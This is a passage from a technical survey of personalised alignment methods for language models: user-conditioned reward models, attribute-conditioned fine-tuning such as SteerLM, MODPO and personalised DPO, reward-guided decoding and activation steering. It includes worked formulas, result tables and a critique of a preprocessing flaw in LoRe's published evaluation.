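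The planted signal was very strong, however, at half the length of the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction usually accounts for about 1/64 of such a difference, so the signal was about 32 times larger than that. The simulated users' preferences were also unusually easy to learn, because the researchers left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. Real preferences could be much weaker and less consistent, and the method might miss them.

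Neither control tests whether Skywork's embeddings capture the differences between real users' preferences, because both controls define preferences as directions in that embedding space. Skywork learned a single reward for everybody, which may have discarded differences that matter only to some people, as seems to have happened in the simulations by Barreto and colleagues. The same method might therefore find a gain from personalization on Community Alignment if it used embeddings trained on labelled users.

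These results don't rule out a benefit from conditioning on the user. The 200 English-language users are a small part of a dataset with about 15,000 people in five countries, and people from different countries may differ more. A few users may also benefit even if the average barely changes. If 10 of the 200 users gained 5 points each, average accuracy would rise by only 0.25 points, which would be hard to distinguish from variation between runs. The method uses the same direction for a person on every prompt, so it can't represent tastes that depend on the situation.

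### The fault in LoRe's results

LoRe had seemed strong evidence that personalisation works on real people. Bose and colleagues reported that it reached 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a shared model. It did equally well on seen and unseen users, although unseen users supplied an average of only about four examples each.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found that it stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected response as a list, which it printed with brackets and quotation marks. A chosen answer might appear as `Take the train.` and a rejected one as `['Take the train.']`. A model could pick the right response by looking for the brackets, without learning anything about preferences. The test data had the same fault, so held-out accuracy didn't expose it.

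Accuracy was about 98% with the fault. It fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model, after the researchers formatted both responses the same way. They also corrected an error in how the code loaded the original model's reward direction, which LoRe uses as a reference point.

LoRe's developers said privately that the preprocessing fault had affected the published accuracies. It is still unclear how the published 71.0% arose, since the released code gives a much higher figure and the same brackets should have helped the shared model too. The published PRISM result can no longer count as evidence that LoRe works on people, and Cai and colleagues also found that LoRe didn't beat a shared model on PRISM. However, the correction doesn't show that LoRe's reward formula is wrong, and LoRe predicted simulated users' choices well in the controls.

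### Positive results with real people

Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on 40 TL;DR annotators, half of them unseen in training. With 100 training pairs per seen annotator, LoRe scored 65.6% and the shared model 60.0%. With 150 pairs, they scored 66.5% and 63.7%, halving the gap. Even if the fault didn't affect these figures, much of LoRe's advantage may have come from learning the annotators' common preferences from less data.

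There is better evidence for P-GenRM, which writes new criteria for every request. It beat a shared reward model on both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Zhang and colleagues also ran it using only similar users' choices, which is close to testing it with the wrong person's history. Its accuracy on PRISM was 7.6 points lower than with the user's own choices, even though it evaluated each response eight times instead of once. This suggests that P-GenRM uses information specific to the user.

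Zhang and colleagues define a user's history as the earlier turns of a dialogue, so what P-GenRM gains from it may be information about the current topic rather than about the user's lasting tastes. The wrong history could also mislead the model more than the right one helps it. P-GenRM differs from the shared model in other ways, since it learned from o3's written evaluations and reasons before it scores. Running P-GenRM with no history would show how much of its lead over the shared model depends on the user's history.

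Ryan and colleagues found that a prompted judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice. The gain may come from information about the individual user, or only from information about what Chatbot Arena users tend to like. In the same experiments, trained personalised models did much worse than a shared one. With an 8-billion-parameter model on PRISM, GPO scored 56.5%, VPL 58.2% and PAL 54.2%, while the shared model scored 64.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the shared model, which could also train on people with too little history for the other methods. Rezk and colleagues also found that personalised models trail a shared one on PRISM, and *Personalized RewardBench* reports that current reward models struggle with personalised judgements.

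*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a richer description of each user, drawn from memories in their own ChatGPT history. Participants gave these memories to a chatbot and compared a response that used them with one that didn't. The paper's model scores each pair on 12 features, three of which concern the use of memories, and combines them with weights that all users share. On 291 pairs with a clear preference, it predicted 72.8% of new participants' choices. A language model judge with access to the same memories scored 59.6%, but it had no training on these participants' choices, so the 13-point gap combines the effects of the training, the nine general features and the memories. The result is at least encouraging for new users, because the model needed no earlier choices from them.

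People also differ in ways that pairwise choices can't reveal. One person might rate two responses 90 and 80, while another rates them 60 and 20. Both prefer the same response. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a scale for each of 1,394 PRISM participants,

rating = α_j · r(x, y) + β_j,

where r is a shared reward and α_j and β_j belong to person j. Few people had given enough ratings for a reliable fit, so the method pulls each person's values towards the population average. The weight on a person's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² measures how much people really differ and V is the estimate's uncertainty. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, the person's own estimate counts for a quarter. As more ratings reduce V to 4, it counts for half.

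Adjusting for each person's rating scale reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.58%, but accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%. The adjustment helps interpret a rating of 70, but as long as α_j is positive, it can't change which of two responses gets the higher score. Part of the improvement also appeared when Raj scrambled the rewards, because some people give higher ratings to everything.

### When personalisation improves predictions

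Personalisation helps most when users often want opposite things and choose consistently. On P-SOUPS, users never contradict themselves, and the majority's choice matches each user's only 51% to 59% of the time. The formula d(2q − 1) therefore gives a maximum gain of 41 to 49 points over a perfect model of the majority. The personalised reward model beat the trained shared model by 37 points, but that shared model did worse than the majority vote. Other large gains came under similar conditions, such as in PAL's test with preferences based on summary length. Wang, Mu and colleagues also found much larger gains when choices followed a single criterion than on PersonalLLM's more mixed users.

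The amount of disagreement between users is, by itself, a poor predictor of how much conditioning on the user helps. At least 30% of users oppose the majority on 27% of TL;DR pairs and only 16% of PersonalLLM pairs, yet the personalised reward model gained 4 points on TL;DR and 14 on PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM's simulated users disagree consistently, so a model can learn their differences. Some of the disagreement between TL;DR annotators is probably inconsistency, which a model cannot predict from any description of the user.

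How many choices a new user must supply depends on how well the system has learned how users differ. Thirty choices were enough for GPO on PersonalLLM, where a few reward models generate all the users' preferences. Fifty choices didn't help on Community Alignment, where the personal part of the model had also learned nothing useful from earlier users. More choices from each new user won't help if the embeddings have lost the relevant differences between users.

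To separate these explanations, researchers could test the same trained model with the user's own profile, another user's profile and no profile, and give the shared baseline the same data and embeddings. They could also ask real people to judge some contested pairs twice. If people repeat their choices but their own profiles don't improve the model's predictions, the model has missed real differences between users. If people often change their answers, even a perfect profile would improve predictions only slightly.

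## Training one language model to accept levels, weights or a user vector

A reward model can predict which of two responses a user would choose, but it can't generate responses. To get responses that fit the user, a developer can train the language model to take the preference profile as an input, so that π(y | x) becomes π(y | x, u). The profile u can be a list of levels, a list of weights or a user vector.

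### Levels written into the prompt

At Nvidia, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained a language model to follow requested attribute levels. They used four steps:

1. They trained an attribute predictor on Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations in which people had rated the responses. Given a prompt and a response, the predictor writes levels from 0 to 9 for seven attributes, in a string such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
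2. They used the predictor to label Open Assistant and about 350,000 conversations from a dataset without attribute ratings. A single predictor applies one standard throughout, whereas some human raters are stricter than others.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model to write each response given the prompt and the response's levels.
4. They asked this model for top quality combined with many different levels of the other attributes, labelled its responses with the predictor, and fine-tuned it again on the results.

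Write v for the levels and y_t for the t-th token of the response. The loss in step 3 is

−Σ_t log π(y_t | x, v, y_<t),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. This is ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, with the levels added to the prompt. Bad answers are useful here. A rude reply labelled with a high toxicity level helps the model learn what the label means, and a user can then ask for toxicity 0.

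Step 4 trains on the levels that the predictor measured, not the ones requested. If the model is asked for humour 9 and the reply scores 4, the reply becomes a training example of humour 4. This keeps the label accurate but gives the model no new example of humour 9.

In 2023, a SteerLM model with 43 billion parameters scored 4% higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Every prompt set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0, so the test measured answer quality but not whether users could steer the model. A follow-up, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), replaced the predictor with a regression model, which worked better, and dropped step 4 because it helped so little.

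### Making the output match the request

SteerLM's loss rewards the model for reproducing labelled examples. It doesn't compare the levels of a newly generated response with the levels requested. To close that gap, Wang, Dong and colleagues introduced SteerLM 2.0 in the HelpSteer2 paper of 2024. It starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the ideal model for a request v:

π*(y | x, v) ∝ P(v | x, y) · π₀(y | x).

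Here π₀ is a model fine-tuned without levels, and P(v | x, y) is the probability that response y has the requested levels v. A response should therefore be likely if it is a natural answer to the prompt and has those levels.

The HelpSteer2 reward model gives each attribute a single score, so the researchers used a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, to turn each score into probabilities for five levels. If the levels divide the scale equally, a score exactly in the middle gives the middle level a probability of about 67%.

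Training then moves the original SteerLM model towards π*. For each of 20,000 prompts, the original model writes ten responses. Each response gets a target share, proportional to its probability under π* divided by its probability under the original model. It also gets a current share, computed the same way but with the model in training in place of π*. An update makes a response more likely if its target share exceeds its current share, and less likely otherwise.

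Suppose a user asks for verbosity 2 and we sample three responses, all equally likely under both π₀ and the original model. Their probabilities of having verbosity 2 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are also their target shares. The model in training starts as a copy of the original, so each response's current share is 1/3. The first update pushes the first response up with a strength of 0.27, and the other two down with strengths of 0.03 and 0.23.

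After two rounds, the score on MT Bench, a test of multi-part instructions marked out of 10, had risen from 8.17 to 8.28. Scores on three other tests were flat or slightly lower. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested only one setting: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. These results don't show that the method makes outputs match whatever levels a user requests, although it is a sensible way to attempt this.

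### Weights in the prompt or in the parameters

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also puts numbers in the prompt, but its users supply weights. It scores every training response with several reward models, rescales each reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and writes the scores after the prompt. The loss is the same as SteerLM's, with reward scores in place of levels.

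The trained model therefore accepts requested scores, so the system has to convert a user's weights into scores. With N rewards, Yang and colleagues request the highest score in the training data for any reward whose weight is at least 1/N. For a smaller weight w_k, they request

N · w_k · (max − min) + min,

where max and min are the ends of that reward's range. Take the specialist from the vaccine example, with weights of 0.9 on detail and 0.1 on plainness, and suppose both rewards range from −2 to 2. The system requests 2 for detail and −1.2 for plainness. For a user with equal weights, it requests 2 for both.

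Yang and colleagues found that a simpler rule, which sets each requested score at the point in the range that matches its weight, usually falls short of the Pareto front. Under this rule, a weight of 0.5 becomes a request for a score of 0, so equal weights lead to a request for a mediocre response on both rewards even when a better one exists.

Most responses in the training data had middling rewards, with few near the Pareto front. A second training stage therefore generates responses by requesting the maximum on every reward except one, which it sets at random. It then scores the responses and discards those that fall below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on every reward. In 2024 tests on dialogue and summarisation, the method reached a better front than reinforcement learning with a separate run for each weighting, using about 10% of the computing time.

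Tsoi and Dönmez describe Directional Preference Alignment, also from 2024, as attaching a preference direction to a reward with several objectives. A direction sets the ratio of the weights but not their overall size, so (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) represent the same preference.

*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) changes the model's parameters instead of its prompt. It combines multi-task training, in which each weighting works like a separate task, with fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the model. The aim is to train a single model that achieves a high weighted total r_w for any weights w it receives. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts the idea to a setting for how much risk a model should take, the method injects the weights into the attention layers, where a model combines information from different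 tokens. Other recent work on single models that serve many trade-offs includes *One Model for All* (2026) and *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026).

With levels, unlike weights, a user can ask for a moderate amount of an attribute. The user who wanted medium detail and medium plainness could ask a SteerLM model for the middle level of each. A Rewards-in-Context model could take the same request, since it accepts scores, but the user would have to enter the scores directly instead of having them converted from weights.

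### A vector for each user

Personalised DPO needs only preference pairs labelled with user IDs, whereas levels and weights need named attributes or ready-made reward models. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) gives each user a vector e_u and places it before the prompt's embeddings, as if it were an extra word. The vector is the sum of a part e₀ that all users share and a personal offset. In another version, each user's vector is a mixture of five shared vectors.

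Training adjusts the language model and the vectors together. For a pair in which user u chose y over y′, write d(e) for

log(π(y | x, e)/π₀(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x, e)/π₀(y′ | x)).

This is how much training has shifted the model towards the chosen response when it receives the vector e. The loss is

−α log σ(β d(e_u)) − (1 − α) log σ(β d(e₀)).

The first term is the DPO loss on a pair with the user's own vector, and the second is the loss on the same pair with the generic vector e₀. If β d is 1.5 with the user's vector and −0.5 with the generic one, the two losses are 0.20 and 0.97, and α = 0.5 gives a total of 0.59. Because the second term covers every user's choices, it trains e₀ to reflect what users have in common, and new users are given this vector.

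Li, Lipton and Leqi trained a language model with 6 billion parameters on about 23,000 comparisons that ten annotators made between summaries of Reddit posts. The accuracies below come from the reward implied by the model's probabilities.

| Method | Ten seen annotators | Unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| Personalised DPO, user term only (α = 1) | 60.1% | 60.5% |
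| Personalised DPO, both terms (α = 0.5) | 61.3% | 62.0% |

Without the generic term, personalised DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. With it, accuracy rose by about 1 point for both seen and unseen annotators. But the unseen annotators all received the same vector, so their gain can't come from personalisation, and perhaps the seen annotators' gain doesn't either. The figures for seen annotators also have a standard error of about 0.7 points. Personalised DPO can still learn seen users' tastes when they are strong and consistent, as it did in Chen and colleagues' test on summary length.

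A generic vector doesn't help a new user with unusual tastes. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) instead uses a second network that takes a few of the user's preference pairs as input and outputs multipliers τ for the language model's parameters θ. The personalised model is π with parameters θ ⊙ τ, where ⊙ is the modulating operation. A DPO loss trains both networks. During training, the second network receives some of each user's pairs, and the others test the personalised model. Like VPL's encoder, the second network needs no training on the new user.

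### MODPO and its loss

Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which Tsoi and Dönmez study, trains a separate model for each weighting of two objectives. Users can still choose a weighting by switching between these models.

Suppose the objectives are helpfulness and concision, and w is the weight on helpfulness. The training data consists of preference pairs for helpfulness, in which y is the more helpful response and y′ the less helpful one. The loss for a pair is −log σ(z), with

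z = (1/w)(β d − (1 − w) m).

Its terms are:

- d is the shift towards y during training, as in personalised DPO but without a user vector.
- β sets how closely the model stays to its starting point. In DPO's exact solution, β d equals the difference in total reward between the two responses.
- m is the concision reward of y minus that of y′, from a reward model trained separately on concision.
- (1 − w) is the weight on concision, so (1 − w)m is the part of the total reward difference that comes from concision.
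- 1/w undoes the weight on helpfulness.

To see why this works, write h for the difference in helpfulness. The total reward difference should be

β d = w h + (1 − w) m.

Solving for h gives the formula for z. So z is the helpfulness difference that the language model's probabilities imply, and the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on people's choices about helpfulness.

For example, suppose y is 1 point more helpful than the other response but 2 points less concise, so h = 1 and m = −2. At w = 0.8, the right value of β d is 0.4, and the model should move towards the more helpful response. At w = 0.5, it is −0.5, and the model should move towards the more concise one, even though y is labelled the winner in the data. The favoured response changes at w = 2/3. At w = 1 the loss becomes ordinary DPO, and at w = 0 the formula is undefined. Changing the sign of m trains the model to write longer responses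 instead of shorter ones.

### When two objectives need a dial

Tsoi and Dönmez asked whether a developer can tell before training if two objectives will improve together. They tried two measurements. The first is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs where the better response depends on the objective. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on the starting model's own responses, which shows, for example, whether its more helpful responses are also more correct.

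Tsoi and Dönmez then trained models with 7 billion parameters at five or six weights for each pair of objectives. They used ArmoRM to score the models' responses to 400 new prompts and compared the scores with those of the starting model.

| Helpfulness paired with | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 6.7% | All |
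| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| More verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 22.6% | Only 0.9 |
| Concision (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 77.4% | None |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 18.1% | None |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 16.4% | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 19.2% | None |

The last column seems to leave out small gains. With complexity, for instance, both average scores rose at all five weights.

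On HelpSteer, where people rated the responses, the measurements predicted the results well. A control for trading helpfulness against correctness would be pointless there and could mislead users. The most helpful of those models had a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and scored 0.702, while the model with a weight of 0.8 scored 0.668, so a user who raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.8 would have got less helpful responses. Each model comes from a single training run, so the difference may be partly chance.

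The dial between helpfulness and concision did work. A lower verbosity score is better here:

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.621 | 0.420 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 0.573 | 0.282 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 0.628 | 0.343 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 0.684 | 0.428 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 0.696 | 0.520 | 217 |

Among the trained models, the more helpful ones were also more verbose. But at a weight of 0.4, the responses were far more concise than the starting model's and no less helpful. A high conflict rate therefore suggests that users may want different settings, but it may still be possible to improve on the starting model in both attributes at once.

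The measurements failed to predict the results on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses. Its correlations were high and its conflict rates moderate, yet every trained model scored worse than the starting model on the second objective. The trained models had become long-winded and repetitive. One averaged 972 words per response, compared with 234 for the starting model. In the worst cases, over 95% of responses repeated a four-word sequence.

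Tsoi and Dönmez generated the responses again from the same models, with a penalty on repetition and a ban on repeating four-token sequences. The responses shrank by more than half. Average scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on both objectives on UltraFeedback, while no pair's average moved by more than 0.04 on HelpSteer. The new averages were higher than those of the starting model under the same rules on both objectives at every weight for honesty and for instruction-following. Truthfulness still fell at every weight, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574.

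Most of the apparent conflict on UltraFeedback therefore came from how the models generated text. ArmoRM scored both versions, so it is unclear whether the repetition made the responses worse or ArmoRM just gives repetitive text lower scores. Its training data also includes HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, so an independent judge would help.

The effect of a given weight also depended on which data the researchers kept. When they dropped training examples longer than 512 tokens, only about a third of the HelpSteer pairs remained. With correctness as the second objective, three of the six models then scored below the starting model on both objectives. In an instruction-following test, the researchers trained the second reward model only on pairs where the objectives conflict, which moved the results closer to a trade-off but did not fully produce one.

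### Covering the weights between trained models

Training a model for every weighting soon takes a lot of compute. With three rewards and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 weightings. Rewarded Soups, an earlier method that Yang and colleagues use for comparison, needs only three models, one trained on each reward. Like the method of Shen and colleagues, it averages the models' parameters using the user's weights. The result isn't always the best model for those weights, because a model's output isn't a linear function of its parameters.

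Tsoi and Dönmez tested merging on a smaller scale. They trained models to balance helpfulness against harmlessness at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then considered two ways to serve users at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The first is to use the nearest trained model. The second is to average the two neighbouring models' adapters, the small sets of parameters that fine-tuning added to the base model.

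Each adapter changes the base model by a product of two matrices, BA. Merging averages the Bs and the As separately, which is not the same as averaging the changes. If B and A were single numbers, both 1 in one adapter and both 3 in the other, the changes would be 1 and 9, which average to 5. The merged adapter would have B = 2 and A = 2, so its change would be 4.

The table shows the average gap in helpfulness reward and in harmfulness cost from models trained directly at each target weight, leaving out the target of 0.5. For scale, the rewards of the trained models ranged from −2.2 to 8.5 and their costs from −2.4 to 13.2.

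| Method | Gap in reward | Gap in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Merging looks best overall, but every target was exactly halfway between two of the six models, so the choice of nearest model depended on a tie-breaking rule. Tsoi and Dönmez always chose the model with the lower weight. Choosing the one with the higher weight would have changed the gaps to 2.10 in reward and 0.78 in cost, so the comparison is little evidence of how well choosing the nearest model works when that model is close to the target.

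Direct training is also an unreliable standard for comparison here. The model trained directly at 0.7 had a reward of 3.54 and a cost of 10.58, while the one trained at 0.6 had a reward of 4.47 and a cost of 9.86. The model trained at 0.6 was both more helpful and less harmful, so even a user with a weight of 0.7 would have been better off with it. The model trained at 0.8 likewise beat the one trained at 0.9 on both measures. With one run per weight, differences between runs can be as large as the effect of changing the weight.

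This is also a control that many developers wouldn't want to give users. As the weight moved from harmlessness to helpfulness, the cost rose from −2.4 to 13.2, so a user could make the model less safe. Tsoi and Dönmez treat the choice of which trade-offs to expose as a governance question.

### When the output doesn't match the setting

Some requests are impossible to meet, such as an expert-level explanation of quantum field theory with the lowest possible verbosity. Rewards-in-Context can create such requests itself, because it turns equal weights into a request for the maximum on every reward, and if the rewards conflict, there may be no response that reaches every maximum. The model still writes a response. Under SteerLM 2.0's formula, if one response has a 0.1% chance of matching the request and another has a 0.01% chance, the first is ten times as likely to be written, provided the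 two would be equally likely without the requested levels. The user gets the nearest available compromise without having chosen it. A developer could at least run the attribute predictor on the finished response and show the user the levels it reached.

Other requests are possible but rare in the training data. Coherence averages 3.3 out of 4 in HelpSteer, and humour averages only 0.7 on the same scale in Open Assistant. These datasets therefore contain few incoherent responses, which hardly matters for training, but the shortage of very funny ones might be a problem.

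The effect of a given level can also depend on the training data. In 2023, Nvidia set both complexity and verbosity to 4 by default. Responses in HelpSteer2 were about three times as long as those in the original HelpSteer, and with the new dataset Wang, Dong and colleagues got better answers by setting both attributes to 2. A user who had saved the old settings would have needed to change them.

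Fine-tuning on labelled examples can also damage the text a model produces. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented SteerLM and found that the trained model moved far from its starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns the text low probability. A model trained with DPO stayed much closer to the starting model. The reimplementation differed from the original SteerLM in several ways, so the original may not have this problem.

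The level can also end up having little effect on the model's output. In SteerLM's loss, a level is useful only if it improves next-token predictions beyond what the prompt and earlier tokens allow. The verbosity level adds almost nothing if the user has already asked for a one-sentence answer. Halfway through a formal letter, the earlier text is enough to predict that the rest will be formal. The model may therefore learn to rely mostly on the text, and the level then fails to steer the output when the user wants something the prompt doesn't suggest.

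In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make a model with 2.8 billion parameters work a given concept into its answers to unrelated questions. For a SteerLM-style version, they fine-tuned the model on about 350,000 replies written around various concepts, each with up to four attributes and their levels in the prompt. They trained another version on the same collection of replies, with a written instruction in place of the levels. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on 100 new concepts.

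| Input | Concept present | Follows the question | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, without this training | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Attribute levels, after training | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Written instruction, after training | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |

Training made a large difference with either kind of input, and the written instruction worked better than the levels. But the comparison favours the instruction, which names the concept directly and has the same form in training and testing. The levels described a finished reply in training, while in testing the system had to guess the four most relevant attributes from a description of the concept. This guess is unnecessary if users set the levels of the attributes they care about.

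Castillo and colleagues also trained a model from scratch with a separate input for attributes of this kind. It scored 1.10 with attributes guessed from the same descriptions, about the same as the SteerLM-style model, and 1.31 with attributes computed from example texts about the concept. So the quality of the attributes seems to matter at least as much as how early in training the model learns to use them.

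## Choosing responses with a user's reward, and whether they improve

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and, when a request arrives, use the user's reward r(x, y, u) to choose among candidates the model generates. Adding a user then requires a profile but no further training of the language model. Rezk and colleagues argue that this approach is necessary in deployment because training a separate policy for every user would take too much computation. However, each response takes more computation to produce.

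### Sampling several responses

In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to the prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward for that user. If the model wrote the vaccine responses A, B and C, the specialist would get A and the beginner would get C. The method works with any reward model that scores complete responses, but it can't help if none of the N responses suits the user.

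Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, estimate how much a user can gain. Suppose the user's true rewards for the model's responses have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with those true rewards. The average true reward of the selected response is then about

μ + ρσc√(ln N),

where c is a constant. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, a perfect reward model gains 1.54σ on average with 10 responses, 2.04σ with 30 and 2.51σ with 100. With a correlation of 0.4, the gains shrink to 0.62σ, 0.82σ and 1.00σ. If the correlation is negative, every extra sample makes the user's response worse.

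### Scoring one token at a time

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward while the language model is still writing. At each step, the system takes the k most probable next tokens and gives each candidate a the score

log π₀(a | x, y_<t) + λ r(x, y_<t a, u).

Here y_<t a is the text so far plus the candidate token, and λ sets how strongly the reward affects the score. The system adds the token with the highest score and repeats. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 version that used a reward model for a single attribute.

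Suppose a response to the specialist begins "Vaccines train the", and there are two candidates for the next token:

| | "body" | "adaptive" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Log probability | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| Specialist's reward | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | −0.41 | −0.65 |
| Score with λ = 1 | −0.31 | −0.10 |

With λ = 0.5, the system writes "body", as the language model would alone. With λ = 1, it writes "adaptive", which leads towards a more technical sentence about the adaptive immune system. For the beginner, whose rewards might be reversed, it writes "body" at either setting.

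Most reward models learn from complete responses, but here they have to score the fragment "Vaccines train the adaptive". A token that looks good now may lead to a response the user dislikes, so the score should ideally be the expected reward of the finished response.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, try to approximate this by assuming that each token's reward is a weighted sum of features, w_uᵀφ. The expected reward from a token to the end of the response is then w_uᵀψ, where ψ is the expected sum of the features over those tokens. The user's weights don't appear in ψ, so a system could learn ψ once and combine it with anyone's weights. This is exact only if the same policy writes the rest of the response for every user. Guided decoding changes that policy, so in practice the separation is approximate.

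PAD gets its features from a second language model, π̂, trained with a loss like DPO's. Write s for the prompt and the text so far. The system picks the token that maximises

log π₀(a | s) + β w_uᵀ log(π̂(a | s)/π̂_ref(a | s)),

where π̂_ref is π̂ before training. Training first fits the features with fixed weights. It then freezes the features and fits a small layer that turns a written preference, such as a request for humour, into weights.

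In the main tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose among ten candidates per step, and GPT-4 compared its responses with unguided ones. When PAD aimed at one quality at a time (helpfulness, harmlessness or humour), GPT-4 preferred the guided responses 84% of the time on one set of prompts and 80% on another. When the prompt asked for the quality instead, the rates were 78% and 75%. For all three qualities at once, the rates were 78% and 69% with PAD, and 76% and 60% with prompting alone.

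Those three qualities are poor examples of conflicting tastes, since few users want an unhelpful answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried eight combinations of traits, including opposites such as expert and elementary, and PAD beat the written request on all of them. No real users took part. Generation took two to three times as long as usual and needed 17 gigabytes of extra memory. Raising β too far lowered helpfulness and harmlessness, probably because it pushed the text away from what the language model can write well.

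### Choosing attributes for each prompt

Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, avoid token-level rewards by putting named attributes in the prompt. They start from a list of 42, such as formal, concise, empathetic and analytic. For each of a user's past choices, the system looks for a set A of three attributes that maximises

log π₀(y | x, A) − log π₀(y′ | x, A),

where y is the response the user chose. In other words, it looks for attributes that make the language model more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. It adds the best attribute first, then the best second one, then the third. This takes 123 evaluations, while trying every set of three would take 11,480.

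When a new prompt arrives, the system finds the most similar past prompt from the same user and adds that prompt's three attributes to the new one. The attributes can therefore vary by topic, but two identical prompts get the same ones even if the user's situation has changed. The three attributes are also inferred from a single choice, which is weak evidence because the user may have picked that response for some other reason.

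On PRISM, EXACT predicted 66% to 67% of held-out choices with three different language models, compared with 55% to 59% when the models were given the user's whole history in the prompt. These figures may be too high because Yu and colleagues split each user's pairs at random and prompts repeat within the data, so a test prompt can be identical to a stored one. In their summarisation data, one user's roughly 40 training pairs covered only eight different prompts.

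They also had Gemini 3 Flash read each user's past choices and then compare EXACT's summaries with unpersonalised ones. It chose EXACT's summaries 72% to 78% of the time. With ten users and 15 prompts each, the margin of error is about 7 points, and Gemini's choices are only guesses at what the users would have liked.

### Steering internal activations

A developer can also change the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes, called activations. To make a direction for formality, for example, the developer averages the activations over formal responses and subtracts the average over informal ones. Adding a multiple of this direction, d, to the activations h at one layer gives

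h′ = h + αd,

and the text should become more formal as α rises. For several attributes, the developer adds several directions, with the user's weights setting the multiples.

This causes problems when the directions overlap. Suppose two directions, d₁ and d₂, have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, and a user wants only the first attribute. Adding d₁ moves the activations by 1 along d₁ but also by 0.8 along d₂. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying the user's weights by the inverse of the matrix of overlaps. In this example, the correction gives 2.78d₁ − 2.22d₂, which moves the activations by 1 along d₁ and 0 along d₂.

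The test used questions about climate change and four values, including factual accuracy and social justice. In one case, a user asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation, and the system steered towards factual accuracy. The correction changed the answer from arguments about cost savings and property value, which belong to the economic value, to an explanation of how to inspect and measure the existing insulation.

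A language model judged whether steered responses emphasized a value more than unsteered ones, so 50% means no change. Without the correction, the targeted value scored 55.2% and the other values 49.4%, a net effect of 5.9 points. The correction raised the net effect to 14.0 points, mostly by lowering the other values to 42.9%. This isn't purely an improvement, because a user who wants more attention to social justice may not want less attention to accuracy. Spillover was clearer with eight or ten values, where uncorrected steering raised the untargeted values more than the targeted one.

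Asking for the value in the prompt had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from that of corrected steering. Using both had a net effect of 27.7 points. The correction helped much less on a larger Llama model, where it raised the net effect of steering from 1.0 to 3.4 points.

Traits also weaken when a developer combines them. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted directions for 36 writing traits in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Formal tone and bullet points were easy to steer, while rhyme and screenplay style were hard. When they steered two traits at once, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on how they combined the directions. When they steered four, most methods produced no visible sign of the requested traits.

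Part of this fading occurs because several of the methods average the directions, so each of four traits gets a quarter of the strength it would have alone. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the overall strength as traits are added. But there may not be much room to raise it, since the methods that didn't average the directions often produced incoherent text.

### Reward accuracy and guided decoding

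Methods that use rewards assume that a more accurate reward model leads to better responses. Rezk and colleagues tested this assumption for reward-guided decoding by measuring how often each reward model ranks the user's chosen response first, how often the full decoding score does so, and how good the generated text is. The decoding score can rank responses differently from the reward model because it also includes the language model's probabilities, which can outweigh the reward.

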